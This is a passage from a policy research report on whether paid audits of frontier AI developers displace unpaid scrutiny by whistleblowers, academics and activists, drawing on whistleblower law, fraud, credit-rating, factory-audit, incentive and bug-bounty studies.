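To separate these explanations, a researcher could survey safety staff at several developers before and after evaluators arrive, and ask whom they would tell about a dangerous model. The answers would be imperfect because people often overestimate their own courage. But if willingness to report outside the company fell only at developers with embedded evaluators, that would be better evidence than press stories about three people.

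### What whistleblower law protects

The law limits a company's ability to treat every other disclosure as a breach. It does this by listing whom an employee may tell, but the lists mostly omit outside evaluators.

| Law | What it covers | Whom the employee may tell | Does an outside evaluator count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers from frontier AI, and breaches of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | No |
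| California's general whistleblower law | Suspected breaches of any law | Public bodies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | No |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Fraud, mainly at listed companies | Federal agencies, Congress, managers, and others working for the company who can investigate | Possibly, if the company hired it to investigate |
| Dodd–Frank Act | Breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No |
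| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | The company's reporting channel, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Yes, if the company makes it a reporting channel |

#### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant of these laws because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The developer can't use a contract or policy to stop them from telling the attorney general, or retaliate if they do.

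If a fired employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. That rule could matter a great deal when a company says it fired someone over how they handled confidential information, but it helps only if the disclosure was protected.

The act's list does not cover a conversation with METR, which is not a public authority and whose staff are neither the employee's managers nor colleagues. Much of what an employee could usefully tell an evaluator also falls below the act's threshold. For example, a rushed safety test or monitoring that missed some runs may be worth investigating long before anyone has reason to believe that it creates a catastrophic danger.

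The developer's permission is therefore the main protection for an employee who talks to an evaluator. If the employee and the developer later disagree about what that permission covered, as Korbak and OpenAI appear to, SB 53 may not help the employee. The evaluator's own staff seem to have a similar problem, because the act protects the developer's employees, and a METR researcher with a desk at Anthropic is not an Anthropic employee.

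Large developers must also give covered staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a developer asked its auditor to run this channel, the act might cover reports made to the auditor, since the auditor would be receiving them for the developer, though no court has settled the point. From 2027, the attorney general is due to publish yearly totals of employee reports to the state. Those totals will omit disclosures to the press, but they will be harder for a company to influence than its own statements about its culture.

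#### Federal law

Federal protection for whistleblowers grew mostly out of efforts to fight fraud. The False Claims Act of 1863 lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, protects employees who report fraud and requires listed companies' audit committees to set up internal whistleblowing systems. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 added rewards of 10 to 30% of the money recovered in securities cases.

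These laws could cover an AI developer that lied to investors or a government customer about its safety tests. They are less useful to an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but has no reason to think anyone lied about it.

Sarbanes–Oxley is unusual because it protects reports to someone "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. A lawyer could argue that this includes an auditor the company hired. The argument would be weaker for METR, which developers don't pay. So an employee could conceivably be safer reporting misconduct to a paid auditor than to an unpaid evaluator, even though the unpaid one has less reason to please the company.

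#### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employee may report to the company's own channel or go straight to a public authority. The directive protects employees who go public only as a last resort, for example when nobody has acted on earlier reports in time or when the danger to the public is imminent. It also protects contractors and their workers, who might include an embedded evaluator's staff.

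The directive allows a company to have an outside party run its reporting channel, and names auditors as an option. A developer in Europe could therefore let people lawfully report concerns to its auditor, as long as the auditor guaranteed independence and confidentiality. But the developer could not use that channel to block reports to authorities. The benefit may be small at first, since most safety staff at American developers work in the United States and will usually fall under American law.

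A simple change to SB 53 would protect good-faith disclosures to any evaluator the developer has admitted. Developers could reasonably object that an evaluator might not keep secrets as well as the attorney general does. To address this, the law could protect only disclosures relevant to safety and require evaluators to store them securely. It should also leave every existing route open, because requiring employees to go to the auditor first would make the auditor a gatekeeper.

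### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Listed companies have had to buy audits for decades, so finance has better data on what happens to whistleblowers when companies also pay auditors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds reported at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who revealed each one. The share of frauds attributed to each group differs slightly between the 2007 working paper and the 2010 published version.

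| Who exposed the fraud | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| Media | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| SEC | 6% | 7% |

Investors, analysts and others exposed the rest. In both versions, employees found more frauds than the companies' paid auditors did. Every company in the sample had an auditor, but employees were clearly still needed to expose fraud.

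In 2002, Sarbanes–Oxley gave auditors more to do and employees more protection. According to the working paper, people with an official duty to look for fraud, such as auditors and regulators, exposed 35% of cases before the reform and slightly more than half afterwards, while employees' share didn't rise.

The falling share doesn't mean that employees exposed fewer frauds, even though it looks a little like crowding out. If employees expose 20 frauds and everyone else exposes 80, and auditors then find 30 more, employees' share drops from 20% to about 15% even though they still expose 20. The 2002 reform also came amid the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm, which gave every surviving auditor a reason to be more careful. The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed.

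Money and retaliation seem to have mattered more to employees than whether an auditor was present. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. An AI safety researcher who discloses a dangerous model faces similar consequences and usually can't expect a reward.

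### Do auditors act on what whistleblowers report?

Kuang, Lee and Qin (2021), in *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, examined how auditors respond when an employee goes to the government. Their sample has 23,923 yearly observations of mostly large US companies between 2004 and 2014. In 770 of these, the company faced a whistleblower's allegation about financial matters. The researchers classed 237 of the allegations as substantiated, because the whistleblower won or settled, and 533 as frivolous, because the authorities dismissed the case.

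Companies that attract whistleblowers differ from others, so the study reweighted the other companies until they resembled the accused ones in size, profitability, debt and other measured characteristics. It then compared the two groups' audit fees and their auditors' opinions on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts.

| | Frivolous allegation | Substantiated allegation |
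|---|---|---|
| Increase in a typical audit fee | About $156,000 | About $363,000 |
| Chance of an adverse opinion on controls (normally 5.9%) | No significant change | 18.7% |

Higher fees suggest that auditors did more work, though auditors may also have charged for the risk of being sued. Their opinions are better evidence, because auditors were about three times as likely to criticise a company's controls when the allegation had substance, and no more likely when it didn't, so they evidently did more than react to bad publicity.

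The timing of these responses suggests that reporting outside the company matters. Audit fees were already higher in the year before an employee went to the authorities, so auditors probably knew about some complaints while the complaints were still internal. But auditors were no more likely to issue an adverse opinion that year, even when the allegation later proved substantial.

Interviews with seven auditors, four of them partners, help explain this. Auditors routinely check a client's log of internal complaints, but they seldom investigate a complaint thoroughly while the company is handling it, and the information they get may be filtered. Some take a busy internal hotline as a good sign. One partner said that "unexpected complaints or lack of internal whistleblowing" attracted attention. Another had to redo all the audits after a whistleblower went to the SEC, because regulators would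 ask whether the auditors had been careful enough.

Kuang and colleagues can't rule out that something they didn't measure, such as a reckless chief executive, caused both the allegation and the auditor's criticism. They also lacked data on tips to the SEC, which keeps them confidential. "Frivolous" may be too harsh a word for some dismissed cases, since an employee can lose and still have noticed a real problem.

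The case of L-3 Communications, a defence contractor, suggests how an auditor could help employees directly. In 2014 the company faced a whistleblower's allegation about false labour charges on an army contract, and its auditor gave an adverse opinion on its controls. One weakness the company disclosed was that staff had not properly reviewed certain employees' concerns about its accounting. By the end of 2015 it reported that it had fixed the weaknesses, and its auditor no longer objected.

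An auditor of an AI developer could examine complaints in the same way. It could check who received each safety warning from the past year and what they did about it, then publish the number that managers had ignored. At OpenAI, such a check might have identified the two employees who said the company was not monitoring its newest models properly. It would also make internal warnings more worthwhile, because a manager who dismissed one would know an outsider might read it later.

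### When one channel weakens another

Kuang and colleagues' results suggest that whistleblowers make auditors work harder. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* uses a mathematical model to identify conditions under which encouraging whistleblowers makes auditors work less hard. The main participants in the model are an auditor who decides how carefully to check a company's accounts, a whistleblower who may report a misstatement, and an enforcer, such as a regulator, who decides how hard to investigate.

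The auditor is careful partly because an enforcer might later discover an error the auditor missed. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how whistleblowing changes that risk. Let w be the chance that a whistleblower reports a missed error. The enforcer finds the error with probability a after a report and with probability b if nobody reports anything. The chance that a missed error comes to light is

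w × a + (1 − w) × b

If w is 20%, a is 90% and b is 50%, the chance is 58%. Now suppose a campaign to encourage whistleblowing doubles w to 40% and the enforcer's behaviour doesn't change. The model's direct effect is that the chance rises to 66%, which gives the auditor more reason to be careful.

But the enforcer will probably respond, because the absence of a complaint is now better evidence that a company has no missed error. Suppose one company in ten has an error its auditor missed, and that whistleblowers never raise false alarms. When w is 20%, about 8.2% of the companies without a whistleblower have an error. When w is 40%, only about 6.3% do. An enforcer with limited staff may therefore spend less time on companies where nobody has complained. If b falls from 50% to 30% as a result, the chance that a missed error comes to light drops to 54%, which is lower than before the campaign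 and gives the auditor less reason to be careful.

With these numbers, the campaign backfires if b falls below about 37%. More generally, according to a summary from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, encouraging whistleblowers can lower audit quality when the enforcer already has strong reasons to investigate and the auditor has little reason to be careful, for example because it faces little legal liability. The first condition makes sense because an enforcer that was checking quiet companies thoroughly has more checking to give up. The model also implies that society should encourage whistleblowing more when whistleblowers have better information.

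The model describes how whistleblowing affects audits, while the crowd-out rate measures the effect in the opposite direction. The model therefore doesn't directly show what happens to whistleblowers when a company hires an auditor. But officials and reporters may reason as the model's enforcer does, and follow up fewer tips when a clean audit reassures them.

A clean audit could discourage employees from speaking. Suppose an employee values exposing a problem at 25 if somebody acts on it, and rates the harm of risking their job at 10. Speaking is then worthwhile if the chance of action is above 40%. If a clean audit cuts that chance from 50% to 30%, the employee stays silent, even if the auditor never looked at the problem. But if officials can ask the auditor to check a tip against internal records, the chance of action may rise to 60%, and an employee who would have stayed silent at 50%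 might speak.

Auditors of AI developers probably have weak incentives to be careful at present, because no established standard defines a negligent AI audit. Evidence from finance suggests that outside allegations are one reason auditors examine a client more closely. If employees stop making such allegations because an auditor has arrived, the auditor may also become less thorough, and more scrutiny would be lost than the missing disclosures alone would have provided.

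## What do other fields show about paid and unpaid scrutiny?

Researchers in other fields have seldom estimated how much paid scrutiny crowds out unpaid scrutiny, but they have tested several of the steps that could lead to crowding out. Some ran randomised experiments, which nobody appears to have done yet with audits of AI developers. The studies covered factories, company bonds, journal referees and students taking a quiz, so their results don't apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

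### Voluntary programmes and the demand for regulation

If a company's promise to hire an auditor reassures people, they may stop pressing for anything more. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested a similar effect in environmental policy through experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Participants learned about voluntary programmes in which companies promised to restrain their own behaviour. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to want much stricter government regulation. The result for activists matters most here because they are the group most like the people who examine AI developers without pay.

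The effect depended on how many companies took part. In a working paper with the same title, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported it "only when nearly all companies" in an industry joined. The published version makes a slightly weaker claim, that the effect was strongest when all companies joined.

Whether the White House accord meets that condition depends on which companies people think of as the industry. A voter who has heard of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would find their developers among the six signatories and might conclude that the whole industry had signed. An official would probably notice that Amazon and Microsoft, which also build models, are missing, as are the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Qwen. The accord may therefore reassure the public more than it reassures specialists. That would limit the damage, since specialists do most of the unpaid technical work, though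 legislators and editors take notice of what worries the public.

The experiments measured demand for regulation, not scrutiny. Voters who no longer want a new law were probably not testing chatbots for deception, so their change of mind would not directly reduce scrutiny. But a legislator who sees less need for a law has less reason to hold a hearing, and a campaign group may move its staff to another issue. These indirect effects are plausible, but the experiments did not test them.

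*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports results that point the other way. Its two studies examined whether people support a law requiring a practice after companies announce that they will adopt it themselves. The announcements could increase support for the law, although the effect varied with people's politics. One explanation is that an announcement leads people to think the issue needs regulating.

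Both sets of results could be right, because the laws differed. Malhotra and colleagues looked at support for rules much stricter than companies had offered, whereas the other two studies concerned laws that would make the companies' own practice compulsory. If the same holds for AI, the accord might increase support for a yearly audit requirement like Illinois's and reduce support for a tougher rule, such as requiring a licence to train large models.

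#### Why companies regulate themselves

Companies choose voluntary measures with their critics and regulators in mind. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models this as a waiting game between companies, activists who can boycott them, and a regulator who can impose a rule. Each would prefer someone else to take on the burden of solving the problem.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why regulators wait. Suppose a rule would cost the regulator 12 to write and enforce, and each month without it causes harm worth 2. Waiting a month saves the 12 if the company solves the problem on its own in that time, so the regulator should wait whenever the chance of that is above one in six. In the full model, too, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

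Who gains depends on whether a regulator is active. Without one, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and the contest helps activists at the companies' expense. With an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent a law, which helps the companies and hurts the activists. AI developers face a mixture of the two, because the White House has preferred voluntary pledges while Illinois and the EU have passed binding laws. A developer might therefore hire an auditor to satisfy its critics, to discourage further laws, or both.

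In the discussion-paper version, Egorov and Harstad (2015) describe activism as a strategic complement to self-regulation, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. If that is true of AI, the most heavily criticised developers will tend to hire auditors first. Audited developers would then face more unpaid scrutiny than unaudited ones, and anyone comparing the two groups could easily mistake that scrutiny for a result of the audits rather than a cause.

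Unpaid pressure may also fall for a benign reason. In the model, activists end a boycott when the company gives them what they wanted. Similarly, if a group campaigned for outside audits and stopped because the developer agreed to them, the crowd-out rate would be positive even though nobody had been misled.

### Private auditors and state inspectors in factories

Locke, Rissing and Pal (2013), in *Complements or Substitutes?*, studied what happens when a company's audits and a government's inspections cover the same workplaces. Hewlett-Packard (HP) gave them its audits of 276 supplier factories from 2003 to 2009. Only seven of the factories fully complied with HP's code of conduct at their last audit, and about 16% had no major violation. HP employees did the auditing, so the auditors worked for the factories' customer, not the factories. That makes these audits less prone to favorable bias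 than audits an AI developer buys of itself.

The researchers then compared two suppliers, which they call Alpha and Beta, each with one factory in Mexico and one in the Czech Republic. The four factories did similar work for the same customer, which makes differences between the countries easier to see. The study draws on more than 70 interviews, nearly all with managers and supervisors. The researchers chose not to interview production-line workers because they couldn't guarantee that the factories wouldn't punish those who talked. Evaluators working inside an AI developer likewise can't guarantee that it won't punish staff who talk to them.

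Many of the labour violations involved temporary workers hired through agencies, and each country dealt with them differently:

- In the Czech Republic, a recent law entitled agency workers to conditions comparable to those of permanent staff, and inspectors enforced it. State inspections rose from 11,673 in 2005 to 12,845 in 2008. HP's auditors found that Alpha paid agency workers only the ordinary rate for overtime, and the law backed HP's demand that Alpha pay more. The researchers call the audits a complement to state regulation.
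- In Mexico, the state rarely enforced its labour law. HP and local campaign groups dealt with abuses instead, and the researchers call this substitution.

On pollution, however, HP's audits complemented public law in both countries. So private and public scrutiny can interact differently within the same factory, depending on the issue.

"Substitution" here means something narrower than crowding out. Mexican enforcement was already weak, and the study doesn't show that officials inspected less because HP had arrived. HP provided scrutiny that was missing, much as AI auditors do when they read internal records that academics can't see.

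#### What HP's audit missed

In 2006 CEREAL, a Mexican labour-rights group, learned from interviews that agency workers at the Alpha factory were on a series of 15-day contracts, which kept them from qualifying for full benefits. HP had first audited the factory a year earlier. The researchers suggest that HP's auditors may have overlooked the practice because the code of conduct did not explicitly cover agency workers. CEREAL reported the practice to HP and Alpha, and pressure from HP ended it.

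This is probably the study's most useful case for AI. An outside group noticed a harm that wasn't on the auditors' list, and the company behind the audits had the power to stop it. If CEREAL had assumed HP's audit covered everything, the contracts might have continued for years.

CEREAL's own work also changed. It first campaigned to name and shame electronics companies. Later, under an agreement with the industry, it took workers' complaints directly to the factories' personnel managers. By 2007 it had handled 237 cases, and the parties had resolved 78% of them by talking. CEREAL's staff said they could win a case this way in one to three months, whereas court cases took one to three years and workers lost.

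Workers gained a great deal from the arrangement, but the public learns less from a private settlement than from a campaign. CEREAL did still publish reports about the industry. A researcher who started reporting flaws to a developer's auditor instead of publishing them would face a similar trade-off, with quicker fixes but fewer public findings.

Cooperation between private auditors and public inspectors can also fail. *Limits of Complementarity* examines a code and audit scheme that retailers set up for Brazil's clothing factories. Weaknesses in both the retailers' scheme and public inspection undermined a combination that had looked promising.

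### When investors paid for a second opinion

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charges the companies it rates, much as a paid auditor charges a developer. Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, charges investors instead, so it resembles an unpaid evaluator in that the companies it rates pay it nothing.

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the risk of default, and its rating changes contained more information. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study, published under the same title, the sample had 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011. Xia estimated each company's chance of default separately and found that S&P's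 ratings became three times as responsive to it. Markets also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades in the three days around an announcement.

S&P seems to have responded to its rival Egan-Jones only when Egan-Jones gave a company a lower rating than S&P had. Xia attributes this to concern for reputation, since a generous rating is more embarrassing when someone else has already published a harsher one.

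Earlier research had found the opposite effect when Fitch, which also charges the companies it rates, became a stronger competitor. S&P and Moody's then gave more generous and less informative ratings, apparently because companies could take their business elsewhere. For AI, this suggests that adding paid auditors may not make audits stricter, and that who pays the additional examiners matters more than how many there are. A developer can pick the most lenient of five consulting firms, but it can't choose which academics test its public model, and a firm that calls the model safe risks having one of them show otherwise.

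If paid audits displaced those academics, the audits might therefore get worse. Evidence on whistleblowing in finance also suggests this, because outside allegations prompted auditors to look harder. A crowd-out rate that counted audits without checking their quality would miss part of this loss.

Xia's design is good, but it isn't an experiment, because Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. It may have picked some just as everyone, including S&P, was becoming more interested in their finances. Xia used three further approaches to check whether the new coverage was the cause, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

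Outside ratings may also have made the rated companies more candid. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* studied companies that Egan-Jones began covering at different times and found that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once coverage began. The effect was larger where managers had more reason to hide bad news and where agencies paid by the companies tended to inflate ratings. An AI developer that expects outsiders to find a flaw might similarly announce it first. The number of flaws outsiders report would then understate the effect of their scrutiny.

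#### Investor-paid ratings are not always better

An examiner that takes no money from the company it examines is not necessarily more accurate. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares Egan-Jones's bond ratings with those of three agencies that charge the companies they rate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was less strict, and its accuracy was similar or lower. Egan-Jones did update its ratings more often. These results are compatible with Xia's, since S&P may be accurate partly because of scrutiny from Egan-Jones, but they don't prove this explanation.

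Investors who pay for ratings have interests of their own. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned the rating firm Egan-Jones in January 2013. The firm had said it did not know whether its subscribers would gain or lose if particular securities rose in price, but its staff knew this about some clients. An unpaid evaluator could be in a similar position if its funding comes from a foundation whose donors hold shares in an AI company.

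### Paying people for what they did for nothing

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would make people less willing to give it and would lower its quality. If the same is true of scrutiny, a developer that offers money to its unpaid critics could get less criticism, even if it doesn't want to silence them.

In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) tested the general idea with two experiments in Israel. In the first, 160 students at the University of Haifa got 60 shekels each for turning up and answered 50 questions from a university entrance test. The researchers split them into four groups of 40 and paid each group a different amount per correct answer. In the second, 90 pairs of high-school students collected money for charity door to door. Some pairs got nothing, some got a sum equal to 1% of what they collected, and the rest got 10%.

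| Payment | Quiz: average correct answers | Charity: average collected per pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 239 shekels |
| Very small (0.1 shekel per answer, or 1%) | 23.1 | 154 shekels |
| Larger (1 shekel per answer, or 10%) | 34.7 | 219 shekels |
| Largest (3 shekels per answer) | 34.1 | – |

In both experiments, a very small payment produced worse results than none. One tenth of a shekel was worth about three US cents. The researchers attributed this effect to people judging an activity differently once money is involved. On this account, a small payment turned helping a charity or doing one's best on a test into a badly paid job.

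The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. If small payments had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the quiz's about 9% of the time, and one as large as the charity experiment's about 10% of the time. Much of the gap came from people who hardly tried. Eight of the 40 students on the smallest payment got no answers right, compared with four of the 40 unpaid students. Nine of the 30 pairs paid 1% collected nothing, compared with three of the 30 unpaid pairs. When the researchers excluded everyone with very low results, the differences between no pay and small pay were no longer statistically significant.

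People seem bad at predicting this effect. In a further test, 53 students could give up part of their own earnings to pay a quiz-taker a tenth of a shekel per answer, and 87% did, even though such payments worsened performance on average. A developer could make the same mistake by offering a token reward for safety reports that people had been happy to send for free.

#### The journal-referee experiment

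Academic referees review papers largely out of duty, which makes them a better comparison for AI researchers than students taking a quiz. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly gave 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* one of four sets of terms: a six-week deadline, a four-week deadline, a four-week deadline with $100 for meeting it, or a warning that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

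Paying referees made them faster. When the payments stopped, referees who had received them were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline, so being paid had not made them less willing to work without pay. The quality of their reports hardly changed. The time they took to review papers for other journals also hardly changed, which is direct evidence that the payments caused almost no displacement. Publishing referees' turnaround times had a smaller effect overall but worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to payment.

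An older experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, which Gneezy and Rustichini describe, suggested that payments do lasting harm. Deci paid some students for solving a puzzle in the second of three sessions. In the unpaid third session, they spent less time on the puzzle than students he had never paid. The referee study deserves more weight here because its participants were professionals doing their normal work. It is also compatible with the Israeli results, in which larger payments did no harm.

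However, none of these experiments covers the most common situation in AI, where a developer pays a consultant and offers other researchers nothing, as when Anthropic pays Accenture but not a university researcher. The researcher may resent working for nothing while a consultant earns a fee for similar work, but the experiments didn't test for this, because they paid the same people whose effort they measured. Their results apply more directly to money that developers offer to outsiders, such as consulting fees and rewards for reporting flaws. For such payments, the referee study suggests that a reasonable amount probably won't ruin a researcher's motivation. It can't show whether a researcher who accepts the money will still criticise the developer, since the referees were not reviewing the company that paid them.

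### Do new bug bounties take researchers from old ones?

Bug bounties are payments to people who find and report security flaws in a company's software. HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for many companies, had paid out $100 million by May 2020. A new programme might draw researchers away from existing ones, or it might attract more researchers to the platform and so benefit all the programmes on it.

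An early analysis of HackerOne's public programmes found that new programmes reduced the number of reports to older ones. A plausible reason is that researchers find the easiest flaws first, so after a few months each further flaw takes more work and a new programme is a better use of their time.

By contrast, Sridhar and Ng's *Hacking for good* (2021) found no statistically significant effect of new programmes on reports to existing ones. It used more data, with over 3,800 monthly observations of public and private HackerOne programmes from August 2014 to January 2020. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in telling customers that new programmes won't reduce reports to theirs.

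They also objected to the earlier result because companies may start programmes when existing ones are receiving many reports. Taken at face value, this would strengthen the earlier finding, because new programmes and reports would tend to rise together in the data, hiding a switch of researchers to the new programmes. The objection works only if reports then fell from a temporary peak for some other reason.

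To get around the problem, Sridhar and Ng used major data breaches at other companies, which might push a company to start a programme without otherwise affecting how many flaws people report. But a famous breach could also make researchers keener to look for flaws, which would weaken the method. Their data also did not include each flaw's severity or how much software each programme covered. It is still unclear whether new programmes take researchers from old ones.

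They also found that security researchers responded only slightly to money, with a 10% higher bounty bringing 1% to 2% more reports at the median, and that researchers cared about other things too, including publicity. According to HackerOne, researchers became much more active in a programme once the company started to publish the flaws they found. An AI developer that wants more outside testing might therefore get more of it by letting people publish their findings than by paying them slightly more.

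The work was also very concentrated, with the top 7% of researchers submitting nearly 40% of the valid reports. If a new programme hired those researchers away, the old programmes would lose nearly 40% of their valid reports while keeping 93% of their researchers. Testing of frontier models is probably at least as concentrated, so counting the people who remain in unpaid work would be a poor measure of how much unpaid scrutiny is lost to paid audits.

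The researchers also cite a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its leading members. Nearly a quarter had kept a flaw to themselves because they feared legal action from a company without a disclosure policy. There seems to be no comparable figure for AI, but this one gives some idea of how much a safe harbour for researchers might add.

#### Google's higher rewards

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that Google received significantly more high-value reports after it raised its rewards, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. Some of these reports came from existing participants who turned to more valuable targets, and others from skilled researchers new to the programme.

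When developers start to pay more for audits, they seem likely to attract new talent as well as redirect existing researchers. The Google result is encouraging because it shows that more money can have both effects, though the shortage of experienced AI evaluators would probably limit the supply of new talent at first.

Every programme in these studies paid for reports, so the results show how researchers move between paid opportunities and only suggest how they might move from unpaid to paid work.

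### Is a paid finding worth the unpaid one it replaces?

A crowd-out rate of one leaves the amount of scrutiny unchanged only if paid findings are as reliable as unpaid ones. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential have had to hire and pay a private auditor every year since 1996.

The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could audit a factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for submitting inaccurate reports. But factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

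For Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half of the factories in each region for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
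- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent agency made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Factories under it also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts.

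Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same auditor reported more honestly under the new one. Keeping a few bad auditors out with a stricter licensing exam would therefore not have solved Gujarat's problem. The same caution applies when AI companies point to an auditor's good reputation or professional credentials.

The experiment didn't measure unpaid scrutiny, but dishonest reporting can also lead outsiders to overestimate an audit. If an auditor finds 20 problems but reports only 12, and outsiders leave all 20 to the auditor, the crowd-out rate in reported problems is 20 divided by 12, or about 1.67. More honest auditors would bring the rate closer to one even if outsiders did nothing differently.

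This requires outsiders to trust the audits, and in Gujarat hardly anyone did. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the old system produced unreliable information, and the regulator barely read the reports. Bad audits are less likely to crowd out other scrutiny when everyone knows they are bad. AI audits may pose a greater risk of this in their first few years, when they carry respected names and have no track record to check.

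#### Which parts could work for AI?

AI auditors whom developers choose and pay have the same conflict of interest as auditors under Gujarat's old system. The clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose would copy two of the experiment's four changes by assigning auditors and paying them from pooled fees. Those two may not be enough, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all four together and could not separate their effects. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy, one of the other two, helped on its own.

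Repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy. A second team can return to a chimney two weeks later and measure the same pollutant. A second AI auditor could rerun a standard test on the same version of a model, but could not exactly repeat an interview or a judgement about whether the model might resist human control. Academics could check the tests that work on public models, which would give unpaid researchers a continuing role in a paid system. Somebody would have to give them the right version of the model and enough computing time.

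### How the studies compare

The table orders the studies by subject. "Closeness to AI" means how similar each study's people, incentives and type of scrutiny are to those around frontier developers.

| Study | Direction of effect | Strength of design | Closeness to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and colleagues | Voluntary programmes reduce demand for strict regulation, most when all companies join | Strong: experiments on three groups | Moderate: similar pledges, but no measure of scrutiny |
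| *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* | Company action can raise support for a matching law | Moderate: two studies, with effects that vary by politics | Moderate |
| Egorov and Harstad | Activism and self-regulation encourage each other | Theory only | Moderate: AI has both voluntary pledges and active regulators |
| Locke and colleagues | Complement or gap-filling, depending on country and issue | Weak on cause: four matched factories | Moderate: an outside group found what an audit missed |
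| *Limits of Complementarity* | Weak audits and weak inspection undermine each other's benefits | Weak on cause: one case study | Low |
| Xia | An outside rival improves company-paid ratings | Moderate: before-and-after comparison | Moderate: the same conflict over who pays, but default is easier to check than safety |
| *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* | Outside coverage leads companies to disclose more bad news | Moderate: coverage began at different times | Moderate |
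| Qin and Zhou | Neither way of paying gives more accurate ratings overall | Moderate: pairwise comparisons | Moderate |
| Gneezy and Rustichini | Very small payments reduce effort; larger ones don't | Mixed: experiments, but weak statistical results | Low: students on simple tasks |
| Chetty, Saez and Sándor | Payment speeds up work and does no lasting harm | Strong: large randomised experiment | Moderate: academics, but not examining whoever pays them |
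| Sridhar and Ng | No clear loss of reports when new bounties open | Moderate: large dataset, debatable method | High for flaw reports, lower for audits |
| *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* | Higher pay redirects existing researchers and attracts new ones | Moderate: one large change at one company | High for flaw reports, lower for audits |
| Duflo and colleagues | Auditors report more honestly when factories no longer choose or pay them | Strong: randomised, but four changes at once | Moderate: the same conflict of interest, but pollution is easier to measure |

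## What evidence could tell displacement from net reduction?

Under both displacement and net reduction, developers buy more audits and outsiders publish less. The difference is whether the audits make up for the scrutiny that outsiders stop providing. To measure that, researchers need a fuller record of scrutiny than anyone appears to keep now, and an estimate of what outsiders would have done without the audits.

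### A log of who examined what

The record could be a dated log for every developer, including developers without an auditor.

| Entry | What to record | Who has the information | What to keep confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | The problem, its subject and severity, the model version, the date and who found it | Auditors, outsiders and developers | Details of unrepaired flaws, and trade secrets |
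| Hours | Time spent on each examination | Auditors' timesheets; surveys of outsiders | Individual people's hours |
| Access requests | What an examiner asked for, when, and whether the developer agreed | Examiners and developers | Names of applicants who fear losing later access |
| Publications | Dates of the test and of publication, and whether the developer removed anything | Mostly public sources | The removed text |
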